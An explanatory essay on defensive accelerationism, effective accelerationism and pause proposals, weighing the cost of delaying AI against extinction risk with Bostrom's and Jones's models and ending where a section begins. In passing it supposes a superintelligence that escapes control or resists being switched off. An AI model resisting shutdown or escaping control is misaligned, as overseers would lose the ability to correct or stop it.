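# Defensive accelerationism and techno-optimism: can AI progress and AI safety be pursued together?

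## The positions and the dispute between them

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that societies should encourage it. Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is a version of it that Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in November 2023. He is optimistic about most technology, but he wants people to build technologies that protect them and distribute power before building ones that make attack easier. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential.

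The dispute over these ideas is mostly about artificial intelligence. AI might cure diseases and end poverty, but many of the people who build it think it might also kill everyone. Some of them want the whole world to slow down. Others want to develop advanced AI first because they think someone less careful otherwise will. The underlying question is whether a society can have faster AI progress and safer AI at the same time, or whether more of one always means less of the other.

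### What the terms mean

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure, or loss of human control. People also use "safety" for things like filtering offensive output. In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that Google's Gemini model had stretched the meaning of "safety" and "alignment", which probably turned many people against the whole concept.

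Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is only one part of safety, because a system that perfectly follows the wishes of a would-be dictator is aligned but unsafe.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It doesn't exist yet, and people disagree about how far off it is.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power. These opinions are weak evidence about the true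 odds, but Alexander uses them to argue against the theory that AI companies made up the danger to sell their products, and they are much better evidence for that. In the 2024 interview, Buterin estimated the chance of a terrible outcome at 8 or 9%.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse and cut people off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which appeals to people who fear a monopoly on AI but alarms those who worry about what a stranger might do with it.

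Most of the people in this dispute formed their positions when AI meant chatbots. In 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) uses this contrast to show how much AI has advanced since 2024, and reports that some people now think an AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away.

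### How the dispute arose

The dispute took its present shape with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories wanted the six months used to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, while other AI work continued, including improvements to existing systems. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including, according to The Decoder, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, but no major laboratory paused.

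Meanwhile, an opposing movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was growing online. Its supporters want people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with markets rather than regulators in charge. The name plays on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the worry about AI had come. These ideas reached a far larger audience on 16 October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) endorsed accelerationism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives. 404 Media highlighted the passage where he condemns "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for a long campaign against technology. As Axios noted in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, early AI investors like Andreessen also stand to gain a great deal from what he recommends, which is a reason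 to check his arguments but doesn't show that they are wrong.

A month later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had given the board this power partly as a check on anything that might risk a catastrophe. The board gave almost no reasons, employees threatened to quit en masse, and Altman was back within days. Outsiders argued about whether the company had been moving too fast, but Buterin was more interested in who had the power to slow it down. Jeff John Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, quotes his view that the episode made this arrangement look like "an abject failure", because it had left the key decisions to a handful of unaccountable people acting on secret information.

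That verdict comes from *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), the essay that introduced d/acc, published ten days after the dismissal. It compares three pictures of a traveller on a road. In the accelerationist picture, danger is behind and a bright castle is ahead, so the only mistake is to go slowly. In the anti-technology picture, safety is behind and a dark castle is ahead. In Buterin's own picture, danger is behind, but the road ahead forks and only some branches lead anywhere good. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #27* presented the essay as a reply to both Andreessen and the growth of e/acc. People on each side liked it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account devoted to memes about AI killing everyone had recommended. Buterin explained that he had taken two fears seriously, that AI might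 kill everyone and that it might produce a totalitarian world government, while most people took only one of them seriously.

Critics of the essay from the AI safety community argued that if strong AI is only a few years away, nobody has time to build all these defences, and someone must also slow the dangerous part of AI development. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling argument against his position. In response, he proposed legal liability and, in case that proved too weak, a "soft pause", a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI.

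The latest round began in the autumn of 2026, when Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that people and companies building dangerous AI should quit and tell the world why. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Alexander also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which safety-minded companies hold a lead over the rest and then pause together to work on alignment. On 28 November Buterin, who counts Alexander among his heroes, publicly objected that this plan amounts to the same race that cruder accelerationists want. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes a passage from Alexander's reply, in which he repeats that a mutual pause is his first choice.

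### Four positions

The word "frontier" in the last row means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time.

| Position | Is faster AI good in itself? | Does technology need steering? | Who should hold powerful AI? | What would count as failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | Yes. Every delay costs lives. | No. Markets find the best direction. | Whoever builds it and whoever buys it, with no central authority | Stagnation, with regulators choking off the technology |
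| d/acc | For most technology, yes. For AI it depends on what people build. | Yes, towards defence and away from concentrated power. Profit alone won't do it. | Many people and institutions, so that nobody has to trust a single company or government | Extinction, humans losing control for good, or a dictatorship that nobody can remove |
| Pause advocates | No, at least for the most capable systems | Yes, and at the frontier it needs a stop, preferably by international agreement | Nobody should have superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents | Someone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control |
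| Safety-minded companies at the frontier | Partly. The benefits are great, but safety work has to keep up. | Yes, through testing, outside evaluators and a speed limit | Careful companies in democracies, under legal supervision | An AI catastrophe, or an authoritarian state getting there first |

These rows simplify the views of the people in them. Many enthusiasts for decentralized AI want power spread widely but care little about favouring defence. Buterin complains that some of them call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". He thinks they have an answer to the particular tyrant they fear but not to a world where attacking is easy, because someone there will eventually offer protection and never give up the power that comes with it.

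The camps disagree about who should hold powerful AI at least as sharply as they disagree about speed. In November 2023 Buterin polled people on three platforms, asking whether they would rather give a monopolist a technology too dangerous for general use or delay it by ten years. He tried three different monopolists and reports, with some surprise, that an overwhelming majority chose the delay each time. The people who answer his polls don't represent the public, but the result suggests that a fair number of technology enthusiasts dislike concentrated power even more than waiting. His alternative to one company with a decisive lead includes open access to models, distributed defences and international oversight, according to EconoTimes in *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

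Pause advocates differ over who should stop, and for how long. The Future of Life Institute first asked for a six-month pause. Its September 2025 statement, with about 134,000 signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single company, which would move its staff to alignment and product work and resume training if nobody followed. Alexander's SURA describes the most uncompromising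 pause advocates, and Irving objects that it leaves out the better plans.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-minded company at the frontier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted by Lifland). His reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. But he also asks for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with roughly the access that employees have, along with a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An e/acc supporter would find these measures intolerable. Lifland calls them a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough.

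Some critics fit none of the four rows. Axios described a camp, many of them academics, who dismissed both the fear and the enthusiasm as "AI hype" and wanted to focus on bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Those harms are real, but talk of very powerful AI is harder to dismiss as hype after AI's results in mathematics in 2026.

### Three claims that people run together

People who say that AI progress and AI safety go together can mean quite different things by it.

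The boldest version is that safety and progress never conflict. E/acc comes closest to this. Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including the ones that technology created, and if he is right, delay can only leave people less safe. That claim is about how safe people end up. He does think safety measures hold progress back, and he attacks "risk management" for that reason. So he holds both that safety work slows technology down and that slowing it down never makes anyone safer. The second claim has to be true of every technology, so a single invention that the world would have been safer to wait for is enough to refute it.

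A more modest claim is that safety and speed conflict, but good choices can give people more of both. An engineer who spends an hour testing a model can't spend it building the next one. A tool that halves the testing time lets her company test more and build more, although the two tasks still compete for her time. D/acc applies this idea to whole societies, and for Buterin the important choice is which technologies to build first. The frontier companies also hold this view, but they focus on how carefully a company works. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland doubts this because he expects that making the risks so small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow without an international deal.

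Pause advocates put the most weight on the claim that safety must sometimes take priority over speed. Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. She also thinks a world that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, because people probably won't forget about the technology if it is so good. Her comparison of stakes only works if the danger is substantial, so it won't persuade an accelerationist who thinks the danger is negligible.

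However, Buterin agrees with pause advocates that AI development must sometimes slow down, and he has supported a soft pause as a last resort. Amodei also agrees, at least in writing. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

Most people outside e/acc believe that good choices can improve safety and speed together, and that development will sometimes have to slow down for safety anyway. They disagree about how much conflict remains after people have made those choices, and about who gets to decide when to stop. Arguments from single examples can obscure this. Vaccines are both progress and safety, but a techno-optimist who cites them has shown only that the two sometimes don't conflict. A pause advocate who cites one experiment that nobody should have run still has to show that the danger from AI outweighs what would be lost by delaying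 it.

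## What delay costs, and how much risk it would justify

The simplest argument against slowing AI down is that people will die who would otherwise have lived. Andreessen makes this argument in his manifesto, where he calls impeding AI "a form of murder", as 404 Media reported. He thinks AI can cure illnesses and stop pandemics, and describes it as a "philosopher's stone", according to Fortune (2023). If he is right, a government that holds AI back for a year bears some responsibility for everyone a year of better medicine would have saved.

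This helps explain his list of enemies, which he says are bad ideas rather than bad people. It includes existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, trust and safety, the precautionary principle, risk management and "de-growth". These have little in common except that each gives someone a reason to reject or delay a new technology. A commentary in Fortune treats the manifesto as mainly a political tract that defends libertarian capitalism and rails against institutions and credentialed experts.

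The murder argument leaves out deaths from haste. If withholding a cure is murder, then so is releasing something that kills people, and anyone who argues this way has to count the deaths from both. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also considers himself a techno-optimist, makes a similar complaint in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, arguing that optimists should work on the risks and not treat the people who notice them as the enemy. The harm from delay also depends on which AI is delayed. The pause that the 2023 open letter asked for would have left everyone free to keep using existing AI to look for drugs.

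### The argument from physics and markets

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, made a more ambitious case for speed in a July 2026 interview with Steve Hsu, a professor of theoretical physics who hosts the podcast *Manifold*. Verdon starts with what people would lose by stopping AI now. He thinks nobody can estimate that loss, because AI helps people invent other technologies and can also improve itself.

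Verdon then argues from physics that progress is inevitable. In his account, cells, companies and civilizations last only if they predict their surroundings well enough to avoid being destroyed. As those surroundings get more complicated, predicting them takes more intelligence, and intelligence takes energy. So over long periods matter organizes itself into smarter systems that capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work), a trend he ties to the second law of thermodynamics. He also thinks captured energy is a better measure of civilization's progress than happiness or suffering, because physicists can't define suffering objectively.

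Even if the physics is right, it doesn't determine what people should want. A forest fire uses a lot of free energy, but nobody considers it progress. Verdon could answer that a fire burns out, whereas he wants civilization to last as long as possible. But people who worry about extinction want that too, so they would disagree with him only about how to achieve it.

Andreessen and Verdon might also disagree about what counts as civilization. Verdon wants a morality that treats minds alike whether they run on neurons or silicon, and says he is at peace with every path the future might take, including machines with no connection to humans. Andreessen's argument is about saving human lives. Verdon's would work just as well if humans were dying out, so an accelerationist can't simply combine the two arguments.

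Verdon's claim that progress is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with the rest of what he says. If nobody can stop AI, there isn't much point in opposing the people who would like to. Verdon answers that people can still "shoot themselves in the foot" by, for example, creating an oppressive regime to control the technology. That seems right, but it means that how well the future goes depends on human choices, which is most of what Buterin wants him to admit.

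Verdon's argument from markets is stronger. Computer scientists distinguish exploiting the best option found so far from exploring others that might be better. A free market produces a lot of exploration because thousands of companies try different things, and some discover technologies that no planner would have thought of. Verdon thinks people who fear AI want to eliminate uncertainty, and that doing so would also eliminate discovery.

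Learning by trial and error works as long as somebody survives each failure. When a company goes bankrupt, its competitors can learn from the mistake, but nobody would be left to learn from a company that built something that killed everyone. So the argument justifies a great deal of experimentation with technologies that can only do limited damage, and very little with a technology that might kill everyone.

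Verdon also claims that people who dwell on disasters bring them about. His example is research on dangerous viruses, which could cause the pandemic the researchers feared if a virus leaked from the laboratory. That is a good reason to be careful about building dangerous things in order to study them, but not to stop thinking about danger.

### How much of this Buterin accepts

Buterin accepts much of the case for speed, writing in his 2023 essay that the costs of even a decade of delay are "incredibly high". His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the last century. The world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them, in poor regions as well as rich ones. He adds that ending ageing may look as utopian now as putting a computer chip in nearly everything would have looked in 1945.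 He also agrees with the accelerationists that drug approval is too slow.

The chart is good evidence that technology has been worth its ordinary disasters. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to record one.

Buterin first disagrees with the accelerationists about the environment, where he thinks people had to deliberately choose a direction for technology. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were cheap and useful, and manufacturers had little reason to give them up until governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Solar panels were too expensive to compete for decades, and public subsidies kept the industry alive until prices fell. Companies did much of the work in both cases by finding substitutes and cutting costs. But someone had to decide that these problems needed solving, because companies motivated only by profit would have been slow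 to solve them. An accelerationist can fairly point out that both solutions were new technologies, and that neither required slowing down technology in general.

On 25 March 2026, Buterin and Verdon debated on a podcast owned by Andreessen's firm. The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) describe the core question as whether anyone can steer acceleration. Four months after the debate, Verdon told Hsu that nobody can stop progress and that the best protection is to spread AI as widely as possible. He thinks the greatest danger is a company or country with far more capable AI than everyone else.

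According to a summary that Coinlive took from the news outlet PANews, Buterin said he isn't opposed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can, but he thinks reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four. He considers a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. He also said that some kinds of progress depend on people and can't go faster just because computers do. His example was an American city where some people build advanced technology while others are homeless. If he is right, a short delay to AI does less harm than Andreessen thinks, because hospitals, schools and governments would have held up many of the benefits anyway.

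However, Buterin wasn't sure that humanity is able to choose the eight-year path. And "four years is fine but 400 isn't" leaves a wide range of delays undecided. Narrowing that range requires estimating the harm and benefit of a year of waiting.

### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has weighed delay against risk twice, with very different results. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* begins with an argument an accelerationist might make. Stars are burning up energy that a future civilization could use to support enormous numbers of people, so every second of delay in reaching them loses a great many possible lives. But extinction would lose all of those lives. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. A delay of a few decades, or even a few millennia, is trivial by comparison.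 Bostrom concludes that someone who cares about all future people should put safety first and speed second.

Still, the wait shouldn't be indefinite, because something else might destroy civilization in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a simple rule that Binder derived in 2021, which says that waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves the odds by a greater proportion than the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If that other risk is one in a thousand, people should keep working on safety until a year's work improves the odds by less than about a tenth of a percentage point, which might take a very long time.

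In the 2026 paper, Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive now, leaving out future generations. The loss from a year's delay then becomes the lives of everyone who dies that year, and he puts the current toll at 170,000 people a day.

He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is in no danger. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She might die during surgery, but without it she will certainly die before long. It's a good analogy for someone who only wants to live longer. But the patient makes the decision for herself, whereas a few companies would be deciding for eight billion people.

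His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without it. If it goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

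A calculation that justifies taking a 96% chance of killing everyone deserves suspicion. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the same formula would put the cutoff at a third. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later, when it might be safer, which is the subject of most of Bostrom's paper.

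Once he allows for waiting, he finds that the best delay is usually short. If the initial risk is low, people should normally launch as soon as they can. If it is higher, they should wait, but typically for less than ten years. Delays are longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and the risk soon falls far enough if it is very fast. People who value the near future more than the distant future should generally wait longer, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that they want it sooner. If extra years of life have diminishing returns, people should also be somewhat more cautious.

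These short delays depend partly on a high cost of waiting. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough that few of them will die in the next few years, so his model makes short delays look about three times as costly as they are. (Over several decades the difference shrinks, because people get older.)

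The choice of death rate can change whether waiting improves a person's chances. Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety work would reduce this to 9%. If everyone waits a year, a person's chance of reaching a safe superintelligence falls from 90% to about 89% at Bostrom's death rate, but rises slightly at the actual death rate.

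The same arithmetic applies to Buterin's four years, in which about 250 million people, or 3% of everyone alive, would die at current rates. I'll assume that superintelligence would have saved them all, which is generous to the accelerationists, and that Buterin's 8 or 9% estimate for a terrible outcome is the chance that everyone dies. A four-year delay would then have to bring that chance below about 6% to be worth it for people alive today. A 400-year delay could never be worth it for them, since they would all die before it ended. But it would be an easy choice for someone who accepts the argument of *Astronomical Waste* and thinks the delay would make extinction even slightly less likely. Buterin's position falls somewhere between these two ways of counting.

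The timing of the delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could test the actual system and use it to help them. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps another year of fast progress, before the easy problems run out. So in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Regular safety tests improve on this plan, because developers can launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The plan assumes that whoever has the AGI is able and willing to pause, and that the system is safe enough to study, which many pause advocates doubt.

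Different people would also want different launch dates. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. But if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, people could wait much longer. In his example, age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, and people would then lose less by waiting 50 years for safer AI than by waiting ten years at present death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. That is a significant gap, because research on ageing could turn out to be a cheaper way to save the same people.

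Bostrom lists many ways that a pause could backfire, such as work moving to less careful developers, a "temporary" halt becoming permanent, or computing power piling up so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends. He says his models don't imply any particular policy on their own. In a note at the top of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he originally planned to analyse how to minimize existential risk too, but left it for future work. The mathematician Olle Häggström still counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people, but he is more worried that the AI race will kill him before he turns 65.

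### How much risk would growth be worth?

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mainly in years of life, while economists usually start with income. Charles Jones (2023), a growth economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of extinction people should accept to become richer. He doesn't claim to know the true risk of AI, and calls the values he tries "completely made up", but his models are useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

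In Jones's basic model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American growth rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to run the AI before switching it off. Their chance of surviving is e^(−0.01T), and survivors consume e^(0.1T) times as much as before. Jones looks for the T that maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by the value of life for the survivors.

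To compare lives with money, he uses a standard American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times that. Running the AI for one more year gains 10% of consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so running it is worthwhile. But as people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. When it reaches ten times consumption, the gain and the loss are equal and people should switch the AI off.

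How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. After T years, a year of life is then worth 6 + 0.1T years of consumption, which reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer, but they have taken a 33% chance of extinction.

Economists often assume that people are more cautious than this. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling of income adds half as much wellbeing as the last. If c is consumption, with today's level set to 1, then wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. This value reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, so people should run the AI for only four and a half years and become 57% richer. Changing only the assumed risk aversion lowers the total risk they should accept from a third to about 4%.

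The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2% a year instead of 1%, running the AI for a year would cost 12% of consumption and gain 10%, so people should never switch it on, whichever utility function they have. The threshold is about 1.7% a year, and nobody can currently measure the danger of AI precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI. In the version of the model with a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about eleven and a half years and accept an 11% risk. Someone who consumes more than about $63,000 a year would want to turn it off immediately. The investors and engineers most eager to accelerate AI mostly consume more than that, so either they think the risk is much lower or they expect to gain something other than ordinary consumption.

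People might reasonably expect AI to lengthen their lives. In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single risk of extinction when people adopt AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. He considers an AI that only makes people richer and one that also doubles their average lifespan to 200 years. He also considers a "singularity", where consumption immediately becomes infinite.

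| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, double lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, double lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth is barely better than 10% growth. In the formula, wellbeing is 6 today and can't exceed 7 however rich people become, so wealth can make a year of life only a sixth better. Longer lives don't have this limit, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from any discount for coming later. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units".

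This makes Andreessen's argument about medicine much stronger than the usual argument about economic growth. People have reason to accept perhaps a 5% chance of extinction in exchange for cheap goods and high incomes, but nearly 30% if their lifespans would really double. Putting Bostrom's 1,400-year lives into the same formula raises the figure to about 50%. That is still well below Bostrom's 97%, largely because Jones gives less weight to years in the distant future and starts from a lifespan of 100 years.

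Jones finds that caring more about the distant future makes people more cautious if AI only makes them richer. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the risk they would accept falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk jumps to 91%, partly because he keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling the lifespan doubles the population, and people who don't discount the future at all would accept up to a 50% risk for it.

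These results contradict *Astronomical Waste* only because Jones makes people choose between adopting AI now and never living longer. Someone who cared about the distant future would wait 50 years if they could get the same long lives with less danger. Jones acknowledges that if investment in safety lowers the risk, it might be worth delaying until the risk stops falling. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to include progress in safety. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing first is the best choice under some assumptions.

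Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying either way, but most people would think the risk of extinction is worse, because extinction would also end everything the survivors would have gone on to do. For anyone who agrees, the acceptable risk is lower than in the table.

### Whether to grow out of the danger or learn about it first

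Halting progress may also be dangerous, because a world without advanced AI still has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The discussion so far has left these risks out. *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2020 and later developed with Philip Trammell, starts from them. In Jones's summary of the 2020 version, existential risk rises with total consumption and falls with efforts to reduce it. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth can therefore make long-run survival more likely even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

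Suppose, for example, that the world faces a 0.5% risk of extinction every year until it is four times richer, when it can afford to make itself safe. At 2% growth this takes about 70 years, and the total risk is about 30%. At 4% growth it takes about 35 years, and the total risk falls to 16%. But if doubling the growth rate also doubles the yearly risk, because dangerous inventions arrive twice as fast, the total risk is about 30% again. If faster growth more than doubles the yearly risk, for instance because people have less time to understand each invention, it makes extinction more likely.

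The argument therefore depends on whether danger comes mainly from the time people spend with dangerous technology or from inventing it. Nuclear weapons fit the first description fairly well, since every year with thousands of warheads is another chance for a war. A superintelligence that might escape control soon after someone builds it fits the second much better. The argument also requires people to spend their new wealth on safety. In earlier work from 2016, Jones starts from the same observation that richer people value safety more, but he concludes that they may want to slow growth or redirect research towards saving lives.

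Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They study technologies with large benefits and large possible harms, and find that delaying adoption can be best if some of the harms are irreversible. Going slowly gives society time to learn how dangerous a technology is before depending on it.

Suppose that a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe and worth 10, and a 20% chance of being harmful and worth −30. Adopting it immediately is worth 2 on average, so a company that looked only at that average would go ahead. Now suppose that by waiting a few years, people would learn whether it is safe but lose a fifth of the benefits. They would then adopt it only if it were safe, for an average gain of 6.4, which is more than three times the gain from adopting it immediately, even though the technology was probably safe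 to begin with.

If people could withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 3, immediate adoption would be worth 7.4 on average and waiting would be a mistake. This is why Verdon's argument about exploration is right for most inventions. A bad phone app does little damage before it disappears, so companies should try thousands and drop the ones that fail. It would be hard to withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, or a superintelligence that resists being switched off.

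Waiting is also justified only if people learn something from it. They can learn a lot about fraud, hacking or job losses by introducing AI gradually and watching what happens. They can learn about extinction this way only if smaller accidents happen first and are similar enough to an extinction-level one for people to recognize them as warnings.

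## Steering technology instead of slowing it

Slowing all technology delays good inventions along with bad ones. If people could bring protective inventions forward and push dangerous ones back, they might get much of the safety of a delay while giving up far fewer benefits. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) proposed this approach, called differential technological development, two decades before Buterin wrote about d/acc. This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

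Bostrom cared about the order of inventions because he didn't expect bans to hold. If a technology is profitable and doesn't require rare materials or a huge factory, someone will eventually build it. A few violations of a ban on ozone-damaging chemicals do little harm, but a single release of microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. So Bostrom wanted defences against such robots to exist before many countries could build them, and vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear to exist before new biological weapons.

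The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily, since people lock their doors even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg surveys past bans and finds a mixed record. In 1995 countries agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Bans on human cloning have held because hardly anyone wants a clone. But in the 1990s the American government failed to stop strong encryption from spreading, because anyone can copy computer code. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. By that standard, governments could plausibly restrict the training of the largest AI models, which takes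 enormous data centres, but would have little hope of controlling a model that people have already downloaded.

### Three kinds of helpful technology

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into advice for regulators and research funders. Their model is climate policy, where governments pushed low-emission energy ahead of dirtier kinds. They recommend looking at a whole collection of technologies, finding the ones that make others less dangerous, and trying to get those first. Sandberg, who is one of the five authors, defines three kinds:

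- A safety technology changes the risky technology itself. Carbon capture, for example, lets a coal power station release less carbon dioxide.
- A defensive technology leaves the risky thing as it is and protects people from it, as a vaccine does with a virus.
- A substitute gives people the same benefit with less danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if people eventually invent them all. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have come before Europeans crossed the oceans. They could then have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas. In a current example, cryptographers are introducing new codes before anyone has built a quantum computer powerful enough to break most of the codes that protect private data today.

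Solar subsidies show how a government can change the order in which technologies develop. The price of a solar panel falls by about 20% each time the total number ever sold doubles, so ten doublings cut it by nearly 90%. Governments that subsidized the first few doublings helped lower the price for all later buyers. This only works for technologies that get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, but many do.

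Sandberg also sees an advantage in promoting good technologies over blocking bad ones. A single funder with good judgement and enough money can get a technology created, but blocking one requires everyone who could build it to decide correctly. If 20 laboratories could each build something dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. If 20 foundations could each pay for a vaccine, and each has only a 5% chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 64%.

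All this assumes that people can foresee what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues say only that both are "sometimes viable". Their journal version, published two years later as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), renames the approach but makes the same modest claim.

### Why Buterin thinks defence makes people freer

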